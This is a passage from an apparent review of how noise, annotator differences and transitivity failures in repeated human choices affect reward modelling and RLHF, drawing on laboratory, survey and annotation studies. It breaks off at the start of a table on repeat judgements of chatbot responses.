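He and Natenzon find that strong transitivity also fails, and moderate transitivity holds, in choices between lotteries. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer adjusted a risky and a safe lottery for each of 21 students until the student was roughly indifferent between them. The students chose a third lottery, better than the safe one in every respect, 95% of the time over the safe lottery but only 78% of the time over the risky one.

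### What the frequencies leave open

When the moderate utility model holds, exact choice frequencies determine the order of the rewards and part of the order of the difficulties. The frequencies in the first example imply that A is better than B and B is better than C, and that A is harder to compare with C than with B. They do not determine the sizes of the reward gaps. If the shape of F is unknown, any two positive gaps can reproduce all three frequencies. If F is known to be logistic, the triangle inequality implies that the gap between A and B is 0.29 to 0.5 times the gap between B and C. The true ratio of 0.5 is at the edge of this range, and the Bradley-Terry estimate of about four is far outside it.

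With limited data, estimating even the choice probabilities requires strong assumptions. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under strong transitivity, the attainable error in estimating the probabilities for n options shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, but that moderate transitivity alone does not permit meaningful estimation. For example, if the options are split into a good half and a bad half, and every pair within a half is tied, then each probability between a good and a bad option can take any value above one half without violating moderate transitivity. Judgements of one such pair therefore provide no information about another. A preference dataset with one judgement per pair is not enough to estimate a separate, unconstrained difficulty for every pair.

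An analyst therefore has to restrict d. Thurstone's Case III adds one number for each option, its dispersion, and defines d as the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. But most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison, so a reward model would have to predict the dispersion from features such as length or topic.

Another option is to fix d in advance. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer how much one person cares about each of 16 to 29 scored qualities, such as the accuracy of a summary, from that person's choices. If Δ is the vector of differences in the scores of two outputs and w holds the person's weights, the log-odds of a choice are

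w·Δ / (τ × the largest absolute entry of Δ).

This has the form of a moderate utility model, though the paper does not describe it as one. The largest difference on any single quality is the distance between the outputs, and τ is the person's own noise scale. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, which fixes their unit. Because the model divides by the largest difference, shrinking every difference by the same factor makes the outputs no harder to tell apart. That is a strong assumption, and the experiments do not test it directly.

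With 100 choices per simulated person, the resulting models won 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% of decided comparisons against an equal-weight model on three tasks. Each simulated person was a language model following a description, and the researchers kept only choices that stayed the same when the order of the outputs was swapped. This filter removes many of the noisiest judgements, so the results are weak evidence about how well the method would recover weights from unfiltered human choices.

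### Difficult pairs or divided annotators

Frequencies pooled over many people can violate strong transitivity even if no pair is hard to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* gives an example from an experiment on snacks. KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58%, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks in only 61%. This looks like a hard comparison between chocolate and fruit. But the same frequencies arise if each person has a fixed ranking and never wavers:

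| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

The frequencies for answers A, B and C in the first example also fit a population in which 72.4% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 20.4% rank them C, A, B, 6.5% rank them A, C, B and 0.7% rank them B, A, C. An analyst with pooled labels could not tell this population apart from a single annotator who finds C hard to compare.

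Some choice patterns can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at least 80% of people would rank A above B and B above C, and so prefer A to C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* shows that differences between people cannot produce this pattern even if each person is also noisy, as long as each person's choices depend only on reward gaps. Difficulty can produce it, but only in a model that drops the triangle inequality. Conversely, three equal groups with different rankings can produce a cycle in which each of three options beats the next two-thirds of the time, but one annotator with a fixed order of rewards cannot.

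The paper then applies a statistical test to the snack data and to judgements of which images look more alike. In both datasets, differences between people explained the violations better than difficulty did, accounting for more of the real data while ruling out more randomly generated data. A violation of strong transitivity in pooled preference labels is therefore poor evidence that the comparisons were hard. The rectangle experiment is still relevant, since areas have a correct order and tastes matter less there.

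### A separate scale for each annotator

Now suppose that all pairs are equally hard but people differ in how consistent they are. Two annotators have identical rewards, one with s = 0.2 and the other with s = 5, and each supplies half the labels on every pair:

| True gap | Consistent annotator | Noisy annotator | Pooled | Log-odds of pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 52.5% | 72.5% | 0.97 |
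| 1 | 99.3% | 55.0% | 77.2% | 1.22 |
| 2 | 99.995% | 59.9% | 79.9% | 1.38 |
| 4 | almost 100% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 1.70 |

Larger gaps still have larger log-odds, so the log-odds preserve the order of the gaps but not their relative sizes. Doubling the gap from 1 to 2 raises the log-odds only from 1.22 to 1.38.

The order stays the same because both annotators judge the same pairs. If the consistent annotator judged all the pairs with a gap of 1 and the noisy annotator judged all the pairs with a gap of 2, the log-odds would be 5 for a gap of 1 and 0.4 for a gap of 2. A response two units better than a reference answer would then look worse than a response one unit better.

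A natural remedy is to estimate a scale for each person. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use the model

P(annotator k prefers i to j) = F(γ_k·(r_i − r_j)),

where γ_k, the annotator's precision, is the inverse of her noise scale. Their algorithm adjusts the rewards and the precisions in turn until both settle. The data determine these quantities only under three kinds of condition.

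The analyst must first choose a zero and a unit, for example by making the rewards average zero and the precisions average one. Annotators must also judge some of the same items. If one person judges only essays and another only computer code, doubling the rewards of all the essays and halving the first person's precision leaves every choice probability unchanged. The two people need at least two items in common, because the scale depends on differences between rewards. A reward model that scores essays and code with the same features can link the two people indirectly, if the features mean the same thing in both domains.

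The theorem also requires a compact parameter space, so the rewards and precisions must stay within fixed finite limits. This means it still assumes a bound on consistency, now for each annotator. An annotator whose labels never contradict the fitted rewards has no finite best estimate of γ_k, much as a response that always wins has no finite reward. This can easily happen when an annotator has judged only ten pairs.

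Under these conditions, Xie and colleagues prove that with enough data their reward estimates have strictly lower variance than those of a model that gives every annotator the same precision, as long as at least two annotators differ in precision. The variance is lower because the labels are weighted, and the right weights depend on the gap between the two responses' rewards. If the true gap is 0.1, one label from the annotator with s = 0.2 carries about 590 times as much information about the gap as one from the annotator with s = 5. If the gap is 2, the label from the annotator with s = 5 carries about eight times as much information as the other, because the annotator with s = 0.2 almost never picks the worse response.

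A model with one scale per person treats every disagreement as noise. Xie and colleagues defend this for delivery couriers judging how hard routes are, where differences reflect expertise, but it is harder to defend for preferences. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers to a coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. An expert ranks them A, B, C, and two generalists rank them B, A, C. Pooled over the three judges, A beats B 31% of the time, and more labels only make that result more certain. Changing the expert's scale cannot fix this, because a positive scale never reverses a preference and a negative one reverses the whole ranking, which would put C first.

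Their model therefore gives each judge a score for every item, made up of two parts:

score of item i for judge k = γ_k·μ_i + residual.

Here μ is the consensus, γ_k is the judge's sensitivity to it, and the residual captures systematic disagreement along a few dimensions. Yu and colleagues make the two parts identifiable by requiring that the sensitivities average one, the residuals cancel out across judges, and the residual item scores be uncorrelated with the consensus. Their main analysis also requires each judge's comparisons to connect all the items.

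The sensitivity γ_k measures agreement with the panel rather than reliability, so a judge with unusual tastes who never contradicts herself can have a low γ_k. Yu and colleagues prove that their estimates become approximately normal as each judge repeats comparisons, even if the panel stays small, which allows confidence intervals for each part. They also report that their model predicts held-out comparisons better than pooled or scale-only models on four datasets of judged language-model outputs. The theory suits a small panel that judges the same items many times. It is less suited to large preference datasets, where most annotators never see a pair twice.

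In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) had eight clinicians rate five possible answers to each of 57 ambiguous questions from psychiatric practice, with about 11.5 annotations per question. They turned the ratings into pairwise preferences and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a slope and an offset for each clinician. To identify the model, they made the rewards for each question sum to zero. This fixes the zero of the reward scale but not its unit, because the slopes can compensate for any rescaling of the rewards. With the offset, the probabilities of preferring i to j and j to i need not sum to one. A negative offset allows for ties, but the result is no longer a pure model of choice.

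### When the right order is enough

For some uses, the size of a reward does not matter. If a developer generates eight responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, any reward function that orders them correctly selects the same response. Sun and colleagues argue from this that reward modelling does not need the Bradley-Terry model. They assume only that annotators are right with probability ξ(Δr), where Δr is the size of the gap in true reward between two responses and ξ is any increasing function with values between one half and one. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are both special cases.

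If the better response wins more than half the time on every pair, a model that predicts the majority choice on every pair orders every pair correctly. The formal guarantee is much narrower. It ensures that the model orders even 86% of pairs correctly only if the model agrees with about 99.9% of fresh labels, which is impossible unless annotators almost never err. In an illustration in the same paper, with normally distributed rewards and one noise scale, annotators label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly.

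The assumption also excludes pair-specific difficulty, because it makes accuracy depend only on the gap in reward. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, annotators choose correctly more often between B and C, whose rewards differ by 0.9, than between A and C, whose rewards differ by 1. A model that predicted each pair's majority choice would still order the answers correctly. But the replacement for Bradley-Terry that Sun and colleagues propose trains a classifier to predict whether a response wins from that response alone. If every pair were compared equally often, it would learn win rates of 74% for B and 55% for A, and so wrongly rank B above A, as Bradley-Terry does.

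A reward model that ranks responses correctly can still lead to the wrong policy when training balances reward against a penalty. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its initial probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the penalty's strength. In the first example, with rewards of 3, 2 and 0, equal initial probabilities and λ = 1, the true rewards give A, B and C probabilities of 71%, 26% and 4%. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks them in the same order but gives 81%, 12% and 7%, so the worst answer appears about twice as often as it should.

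### Averaging over people with different tastes

A developer who trains one model for everyone also has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under weak conditions, a weighted average of people's rewards is the only objective that makes this problem well defined. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each person's rewards, so adding 10 to all of one person's rewards fits the data equally well. That shift can change which response has the highest minimum reward across people, but not which has the highest average.

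Shirali and colleagues also show that anonymous comparisons cannot determine the average reward. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A by one unit, 30% prefer B by five, and everyone has s = 1. A wins 51.4% of comparisons, and it would win equally often if every annotator preferred A by 0.055. B's average reward is 0.8 higher than A's in the first population but 0.055 lower in the second. If each annotator gave only one label, no number of labels would be enough to distinguish the two populations.

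Direct preference optimization, given enough data, instead ranks responses by their win rate against the alternatives in the dataset, which social choice theorists call the Borda count. That ranking depends on the noise scale. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of user and three responses, for which the win rates work out as follows:

| Response | Reward, type 1 | Reward, type 2 | Average | Win rate, s = 1 | Win rate, s = 2 |
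|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 45.2% | 44.6% |

Response 2 has the highest average reward, but it ranks first only when the annotators are noisier. At s = 1, users of type 2 choose it over response 3 almost every time, so the win rate barely reflects how strong that preference is. At s = 2, a strong preference is easier to distinguish from a mild one.

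### Why less noise can hurt

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from this effect. In their model, users have different utilities, all between 0 and 1, but share one inverse scale β = 1/s. They define the distortion of a training method as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half the achievable utility.

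They compare standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a policy no other policy beats more than half the time. The distortion of Nash learning is at most

(β/2)·(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. No method can guarantee less if each user supplies a single comparison.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set out a short proof of the upper bound. Suppose a user gets utility a from the learned policy's response and b from the best policy's response. The probability that she prefers the first, minus the probability that she prefers the second, satisfies

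2σ(β(a − b)) − 1 ≤ 2β·(a/4 − ℓb), with ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic function at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. Unlike the left side, the right side is linear in the two utilities, so its average over users depends only on the average utilities. Under Nash learning, the average of the left side is at least zero against any rival policy. The best average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the learned policy's, which is the formula above.

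| β | Worst-case distortion | Share of best utility guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 20% |

When β is small, the logistic function is almost linear over the whole range of utilities, so a user who cares twice as much moves the win rate about twice as far. When β is large, the curve flattens, and a mild preference moves the win rate nearly as far as an intense one. In the limit of noiseless choices, each user's choices reveal only how they rank the options. Intensity would then have to be inferred from another source, such as response times.

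Since utilities span at most one unit, the ratio of a utility gap to the noise scale can be at most β, so a limit on β also limits this ratio.

For standard RLHF without a limit on how far the policy may move, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at least about β and at most proportional to β². With a limit on divergence from the starting model, the distortion grows at least exponentially in β. If the two responses in each pair are sampled in a correlated way, no function of β bounds it. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The exponential factor from the range of rewards, by contrast, affects the number of labels needed, so more labels can compensate for it, whereas distortion remains even with infinitely many labels. These results are worst cases over constructed populations and do not estimate the loss in any deployed model.

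Adding noise to real labels would still be a bad idea in most cases. The theorems assume unlimited comparisons. With a finite sample, the guarantee that Brodkey and colleagues prove includes a loss of 2ε/β from estimation error, where ε is the remaining error in the preference margins. For the same ε, this loss in average utility is ten times as large at β = 0.1 as at β = 1.

Assuming a common β also gives more influence to annotators who choose more consistently. If the utility gaps δ are small relative to the noise scale s, the log-odds of the pooled labels are roughly the average of δ/s over people. An annotator with s = 0.2 then has 25 times the influence of one with s = 5 who feels equally strongly. Estimating a precision for each person does not solve this if tastes differ too, because each person's choices reveal only the ratio of their gaps to their noise. To compare people, the developer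 has to fix a common unit, for instance by assuming that everyone's utilities span the same range.

Knowing who the users are can reduce distortion. Brodkey and colleagues learn a policy that can treat groups of users differently, and prove that it meets the Nash bound within every group at once. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the policy can choose it, the group's distortion approaches one. On human ratings of four coffees, their policy had an average distortion of 1.08 in the worst-off group, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. But they simulated the pairwise choices from the ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether real drinkers share a single β.

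## Laboratory and survey studies of repeated human choice

Psychologists, economists and survey researchers have asked people the same question twice for more than a century. Most of their subjects chose between gambles, consumer products or political positions, which are simpler than two long texts, but the results are still directly relevant to whether people have stable rewards and whether a single noise scale s describes their choices.

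Participants' memory of their earlier judgements was a problem from the start. Wells (1908), in *On the Variability*, had five people rank fifty picture postcards by preference several times. He used a long series and left as much time as possible between sittings to make earlier judgements harder to remember. Later experimenters often hid the repeats among irrelevant questions instead.

### Betting on poker dice

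Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, wanted to measure how much individual people valued different amounts of money. Between February and May 1949, ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen gambled for small sums in a Harvard laboratory. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, a player saw a hand of poker dice, the odds of beating it and a prize. He could refuse the bet, or roll five dice and either win the prize or lose 5 cents.

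Expected utility theory, which the experiment relied on, has no room for wavering. It holds that people compare gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability, and always take the better one. Mosteller and Nogee borrowed Thurstone's idea of fluctuating judgement and counted a player as indifferent when he accepted a bet half the time. If p is the probability of winning, and losing 5 cents has a utility of −1, indifference to a prize M means

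p·u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

For example, if the dice beat a hand one time in three, the prize at which a player accepted the bet half the time has a utility of 2. Mosteller and Nogee found seven such points for each player, with utilities from 0.5 to 101.

As the prize rose, players accepted gradually more often. The range of prizes over which acceptance rises measures the noise in money, an outside unit that choices between two essays lack. Under a logistic model, acceptance goes from 25% to 75% when the reward gap grows by 2.2s, where s is the noise scale. If adding 4 cents to the prize produces that change, s is worth about 1.8 cents of prize on that hand.

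The smooth curves are weaker evidence than they look, because Mosteller and Nogee estimated the utilities from the same choices they plotted. They acknowledged that their method guaranteed 50% acceptance at a gap of zero. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) avoided this circularity by estimating each participant's utility function from 20 pairs of lotteries, then using it to predict how consistently the same person would choose in 37 other pairs. Participants changed their answers more often when the estimated gap was small. This is good evidence that inconsistency depends on the reward gap, though it does not show that s is the same for every pair.

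### A hundred questions, twice

Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked subjects the same 100 questions about pairs of gambles on two occasions. The usually quoted figure is that about a quarter of the answers changed. If we ignore the option of declaring indifference, which complicates the calculation, 75% repeat agreement implies an average flip rate between 15% and 25%.

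Orme and Hey followed Thurstone in adding a random error to the difference in value between two gambles. A rival model gives people the same probability of a mistake on every question, however far apart the options are in value, so their choice probabilities could never approach 0 or 1. The results of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues are evidence against this model as a complete account, but people could still make a small rate of careless mistakes in addition to the errors Thurstone described.

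Practice might remove some of the noise. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, tested whether subjects settled on a clear pattern of preferences as they gained experience. The noise faded for some subjects and stayed high for others. A model with the same s for every subject at every stage of the experiment would be wrong about both the differences between subjects and the changes over time.

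### Changing an answer on purpose

Some people may vary their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 participants to choose between lotteries and paid them for one round drawn at random. In one part, each question came up three times with others in between, and 90% of participants changed an answer at least once. In a later part, participants answered each question three times in a row, knowing in advance that they would, and 71% changed an answer at least once.

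A passing mood or a mistake in weighing the options can't easily explain the second result if the person can reuse the conclusion she reached a moment ago. In a questionnaire at the end, most of those who had changed their answers in immediate repeats said they did so on purpose, typically to hedge. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore concluded that deliberate randomisation was the main cause of inconsistency in their data. They also reported that differences in expected utility predicted inconsistency poorly, and that participants changed their answers almost exclusively on "hard" questions, in which neither lottery was clearly better.

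Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the spaced repeats and found a flaw in that argument. The hard pairs had very small utility gaps and the easy pairs had large ones, with nothing in between. Once a regression includes a label for hard and easy pairs, almost no variation in the gap remains. In new data with many intermediate pairs, the size of the gap did predict inconsistency.

They also let participants randomise openly, and rejected the hypothesis that the mixtures people picked matched the proportions in their repeated choices. In another experiment, participants could pay to toss a coin, but did so only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 never did. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, likewise attributes most choices of a mixture to noisy choice and only a small proportion to a taste for mixing.

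Deliberate variation therefore probably explains little of the inconsistency between spaced, unannounced repeats. It matters more when people know a repeat is coming, because hedging then lowers repeat agreement even without any noise in judgement.

When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues halved all the prizes in some pairs, participants tossed a free coin more often. This suggests that the noise scale s did not shrink in proportion to the stakes. If it had, δ/s would have stayed roughly the same and participants would have had no reason to toss more. The inference is indirect, because leaving a decision to a coin also risks less money when the prizes are smaller.

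### Preferences that run in a circle

With more repeats per pair, researchers can see patterns that noise cannot produce. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) built five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). Each step raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Cards displayed the chances as sectors of a disc, so small differences were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and choose between neighbouring gambles by prize, but to choose by probability when the gambles were far apart.

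He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for signs of this pattern and kept eight. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight judged every pair 20 times. One student made these choices:

| Share choosing the row gamble | over b | over c | over d | over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

The student preferred each of gambles a to d to the next one in the sequence, yet preferred e to a. Under a Bradley-Terry model, adding the log-odds of the four neighbouring pairs gives a 99.7% probability of choosing a over e. Even a model with a separate noise scale for each pair could not produce this cycle. The student's answers were also quite noisy, and two answers to the same pair matched only about 60% of the time on average, so a low repeat agreement rate can hide a systematic rule.

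A statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that majority choices form an order, for five of the eight students. In a second experiment, Tversky selected 15 of 36 undergraduates and had them choose between college applicants described by three scores. About 31% of triples were intransitive, while the best-fitting transitive model predicted 20%. None of the 15 realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few emphatically denied it.

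Tversky set out to show that reliable cycles are possible, and his screening means the study cannot be used to estimate how common they are. Later researchers doubted that he had shown even that they are possible. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that his analysis did not allow each participant a different true preference order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined his data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference was lacking.

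A person may have a consistent order of preference on each trial but a different order the next week. The student in the table could be such a person. The four neighbouring preferences failed on 25%, 15%, 20% and 15% of trials, a total of 75%, so all four would have held together on at least 25% of trials. On those trials, a would have to beat e. It won 3 times out of 20 rather than the expected 5 or more, but a person with a true rate of 25% would produce three or fewer wins about 22% of the time, so this comparison is too weak to rule out a changing order. A changing order would still violate the assumption of stable rewards, even if the order were rational at each moment.

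Birnbaum (2010) ran new tests and found few people whose choices fitted the kind of rule Tversky proposed. Cycles are therefore probably a minor problem for ordinary choices, although options that trade off two visible features in small steps might produce them.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Preference reversals are more robust. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In their first experiment, subjects chose between the bets in each pair and later stated a price for each bet. Of 173 subjects, 127 put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the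 safer bet, while 144 never put the higher price on the safer bet when they had chosen the long shot.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) expected real incentives to eliminate preference reversals, but the reversals persisted. Excluding ties, subjects who played for money chose the safer bet 36% of the time but gave it the higher price only 18% of the time.

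Could noise alone do this? Suppose that each subject has one true order, and makes independent errors in choosing and in pricing. Let π be the share of cases in which the safer bet is truly preferred, and let c and q be the error rates in choosing and pricing. The share of reversals in the predicted direction minus the share in the opposite direction is then

(2π − 1)(q − c).

In this model, reversals are more common in one direction only if one bet is more popular and one task has a higher error rate. Grether and Plott's figures fit if the safer bet is truly preferred in 12% of cases, choices are wrong 32% of the time and pairs of prices rank the bets wrongly 8% of the time. These values are odd because naming prices would have to be far more reliable than picking a bet. They also imply, and a repeat test could check, that the same people would repeat their choices between these bets only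 57% of the time.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, looked for the source more directly by adding a sure sum between the two prices. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet, but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If she then takes a sure $4 over the long shot, her price for the long shot was too high, judged by her own choices. If she prefers the long shot to $4 and $4 to the safer bet, her choices are circular. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circular in this way, and roughly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. Single answers contain noise, so these shares are approximate, but overpricing is by far the largest category. A common explanation is that people give more weight to the dollar prize when they have to answer in dollars.

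### Survey answers that change

Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 expected by chance. On whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart were about as strongly correlated as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the correlation should have been weaker over the longer interval. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on the issue, and that the rest had no real attitude and answered as if at random.

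Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, gave a different explanation of the same numbers. If everyone has a fixed opinion but vague questions produce error in the answers, correlations will be low at any interval. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2015), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, describe the same problem in laboratory experiments, where error weakens the estimated relations between measures. Three interviews allow a correction. If opinions drift steadily and errors are independent,

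reliability = r₁₂·r₂₃ / r₁₃,

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. With 0.4 for all three correlations, reliability is 0.4 and opinions are perfectly stable. If r₁₃ were only 0.3, reliability would be 0.53 and true opinions two years apart would correlate at 0.75. After correcting for error, Achen found that opinions were very stable. He also found that education and political interest explained little of the error, and took this as a sign that the questions were at fault more than the people.

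The correction shows that opinions did not drift much, but it doesn't establish whether Converse's random answerers exist. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, two very different populations can produce the same results over three interviews. In one, 40% of people never change their answer and 60% toss a coin. In the other, everyone has a fixed opinion but gives the wrong answer 18% of the time. In both, the correlation between any two interviews is 0.4, and 55% of people give the same answer all three times. A fourth interview would separate them only slightly, with 47.5% of the first population and 44.5% of the second giving the same answer every time. Researchers who side with Achen therefore often average several questions on one topic. The average is more stable than any single answer, as expected if people have underlying attitudes. That supports Achen on broad attitudes,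 but a person with a stable general outlook may still have no opinion on a specific issue such as public housing.

### Measuring relative noise

Survey researchers in marketing and transport have estimated how much the noise scale itself changes. One data set can't reveal its own s, but two can reveal the ratio of theirs. Suppose travellers choose between train journeys, and w is a vector of weights on time, price and number of changes. A logit model estimates w/s₁ in one survey and w/s₂ in the other. If the weights are the same, dividing one set of estimates by the other cancels them and leaves s₂/s₁ for every attribute:

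| | Per minute | Per pound | Per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey 1 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Survey 2, same tastes | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Survey 2, different tastes | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.70 |

Every coefficient in the second row is half as large as in the first, so the noise scale in that survey is twice as high. Travellers in both surveys would pay 25 pence to save a minute. The coefficients in the third row are not a constant multiple of those in the first, because these travellers dislike changing trains more relative to everything else.

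Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, turned this into a two-stage test. The analyst first fits a separate model to each survey, then a joint model with common weights and one free ratio of scales. With K attributes, the joint model has K − 1 fewer parameters, and a likelihood-ratio test shows whether it fits significantly worse. If it doesn't, the analyst tests whether the ratio is one. A test of equal coefficients alone will reject equality in both the second and third rows, so an analyst who skips the first stage could mistake the second row's difference in noise for a difference in taste.

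With a single attribute, K − 1 is zero and there is nothing to test. Having many attributes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If travellers in the second survey cared half as much about every attribute, the analyst would mistake this for twice the noise. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, make this objection to models meant to estimate a separate scale for each person. Multiplying all of one person's weights by a common factor is one kind of variation in tastes, so these models may fit better only because they describe tastes more flexibly. Estimates of relative scale are more convincing when the same people answer under different conditions, because there is less reason to expect their weights to grow or shrink together.

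Studies of this kind often let s depend on features of the task. Caussade and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choice Experiment Estimates*, varied the design of a survey on route choice. Choices became noisier with more attributes per option and, to a lesser extent, with more options. Noise fell over the first nine or ten questions and then rose, which looks like practice followed by fatigue. The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Bradley and Daly (1994) found signs of it in an earlier travel survey, but Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not Bored Yet*, re-examined several data sets and found little support for it. The effect of complexity seems better established than that of fatigue.

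### Error or construction

These disputes reflect two views of what a preference is. On one view, people have stable values and report them with error. On the other, set out by Slovic (1995) in *The Construction of Preference*, people often have no ready answer and work one out when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. McFadden and colleagues (2005) similarly describe survey answers as best guesses that rest on heuristics and may be severely biased.

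The error view explains why acceptance rises gradually with the prize, why people waver most when options are close, and why survey correlations hardly fall over time. It does not easily explain preference reversals, because random error would not lead people to overprice the long shot in particular. The construction view easily explains that bias. It also explains the behaviour of Tversky's students, one of whom described his rule in an interview almost exactly as Tversky had predicted. Choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend a choice they never made, fit this view too. But it predicts less precisely how often a person will waver on a given pair, and it usually has to assume some noise as well.

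Someone who constructs her preference by applying the same rule each time she sees a question will repeat her answers perfectly, so high repeat agreement is poor evidence for values that exist apart from the question. A better test is to have people price the bets many times and also choose between them many times. If the error view is right, and errors have no consistent direction, the average price and the majority choice will come to favour the same bet. If people construct their preferences differently in the two formats, the two measures will favour different bets however often people answer. The noise scale s could then be close to zero in both formats even though the two sets of answers imply opposite rewards.

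## Studies in which the same annotator judges the same output again

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed natural language processing research in *Consistency is Key* and found that researchers rarely measure how often annotators agree with themselves when they judge the same item twice. Researchers usually measure agreement between different annotators, which cannot separate inconsistency in one person's judgements from differences in taste between people.

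Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time in experiments on four language tasks. Orme and Hey's subjects changed about the same share of their answers to questions about gambles. Their answers imply a flip rate of 15% to 25%, which applies only to tasks with two possible labels.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels used in RLHF do not express real preferences, and want developers to test for this. They estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations, at 50 cents each, adds only $250 to a budget of $5,000. Those 500 repeats would measure a dataset's agreement rate to within about four percentage points, but would give a much less precise estimate for any one annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues ask for at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If an annotator matches her earlier choice on 15 of 20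 pairs, her true agreement rate could be anywhere from 53% to 89%, and her probability of picking the better response anywhere from 0.62 to 0.94.

They also suggest that an annotator whose self-agreement is near 50% probably has no preferences to report. This is too strict for two-way choices. An annotator who picks the better response 65% of the time agrees with herself only 54.5% of the time, but a developer with many such labels can learn which responses are better.

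### Ten people, three days apart

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a repeat test on pairwise choices between chatbot responses, the kind of data that reward models use. The researchers wanted to know whether people like a chatbot to use what it knows about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history, and a language model answered each query twice, once with facts about the participant and once without. Participants marked one response as "much better" or "slightly better", or marked the two as "about the same".

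Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. In all 75, they had originally preferred one side. The last two columns of the table apply the repeat-agreement formula, a = p² + (1 − p)², as if every pair in a row had the same p:

| First answer | Same side on repeat | Rate | Picks the better response, p | Log-odds, δ/s |
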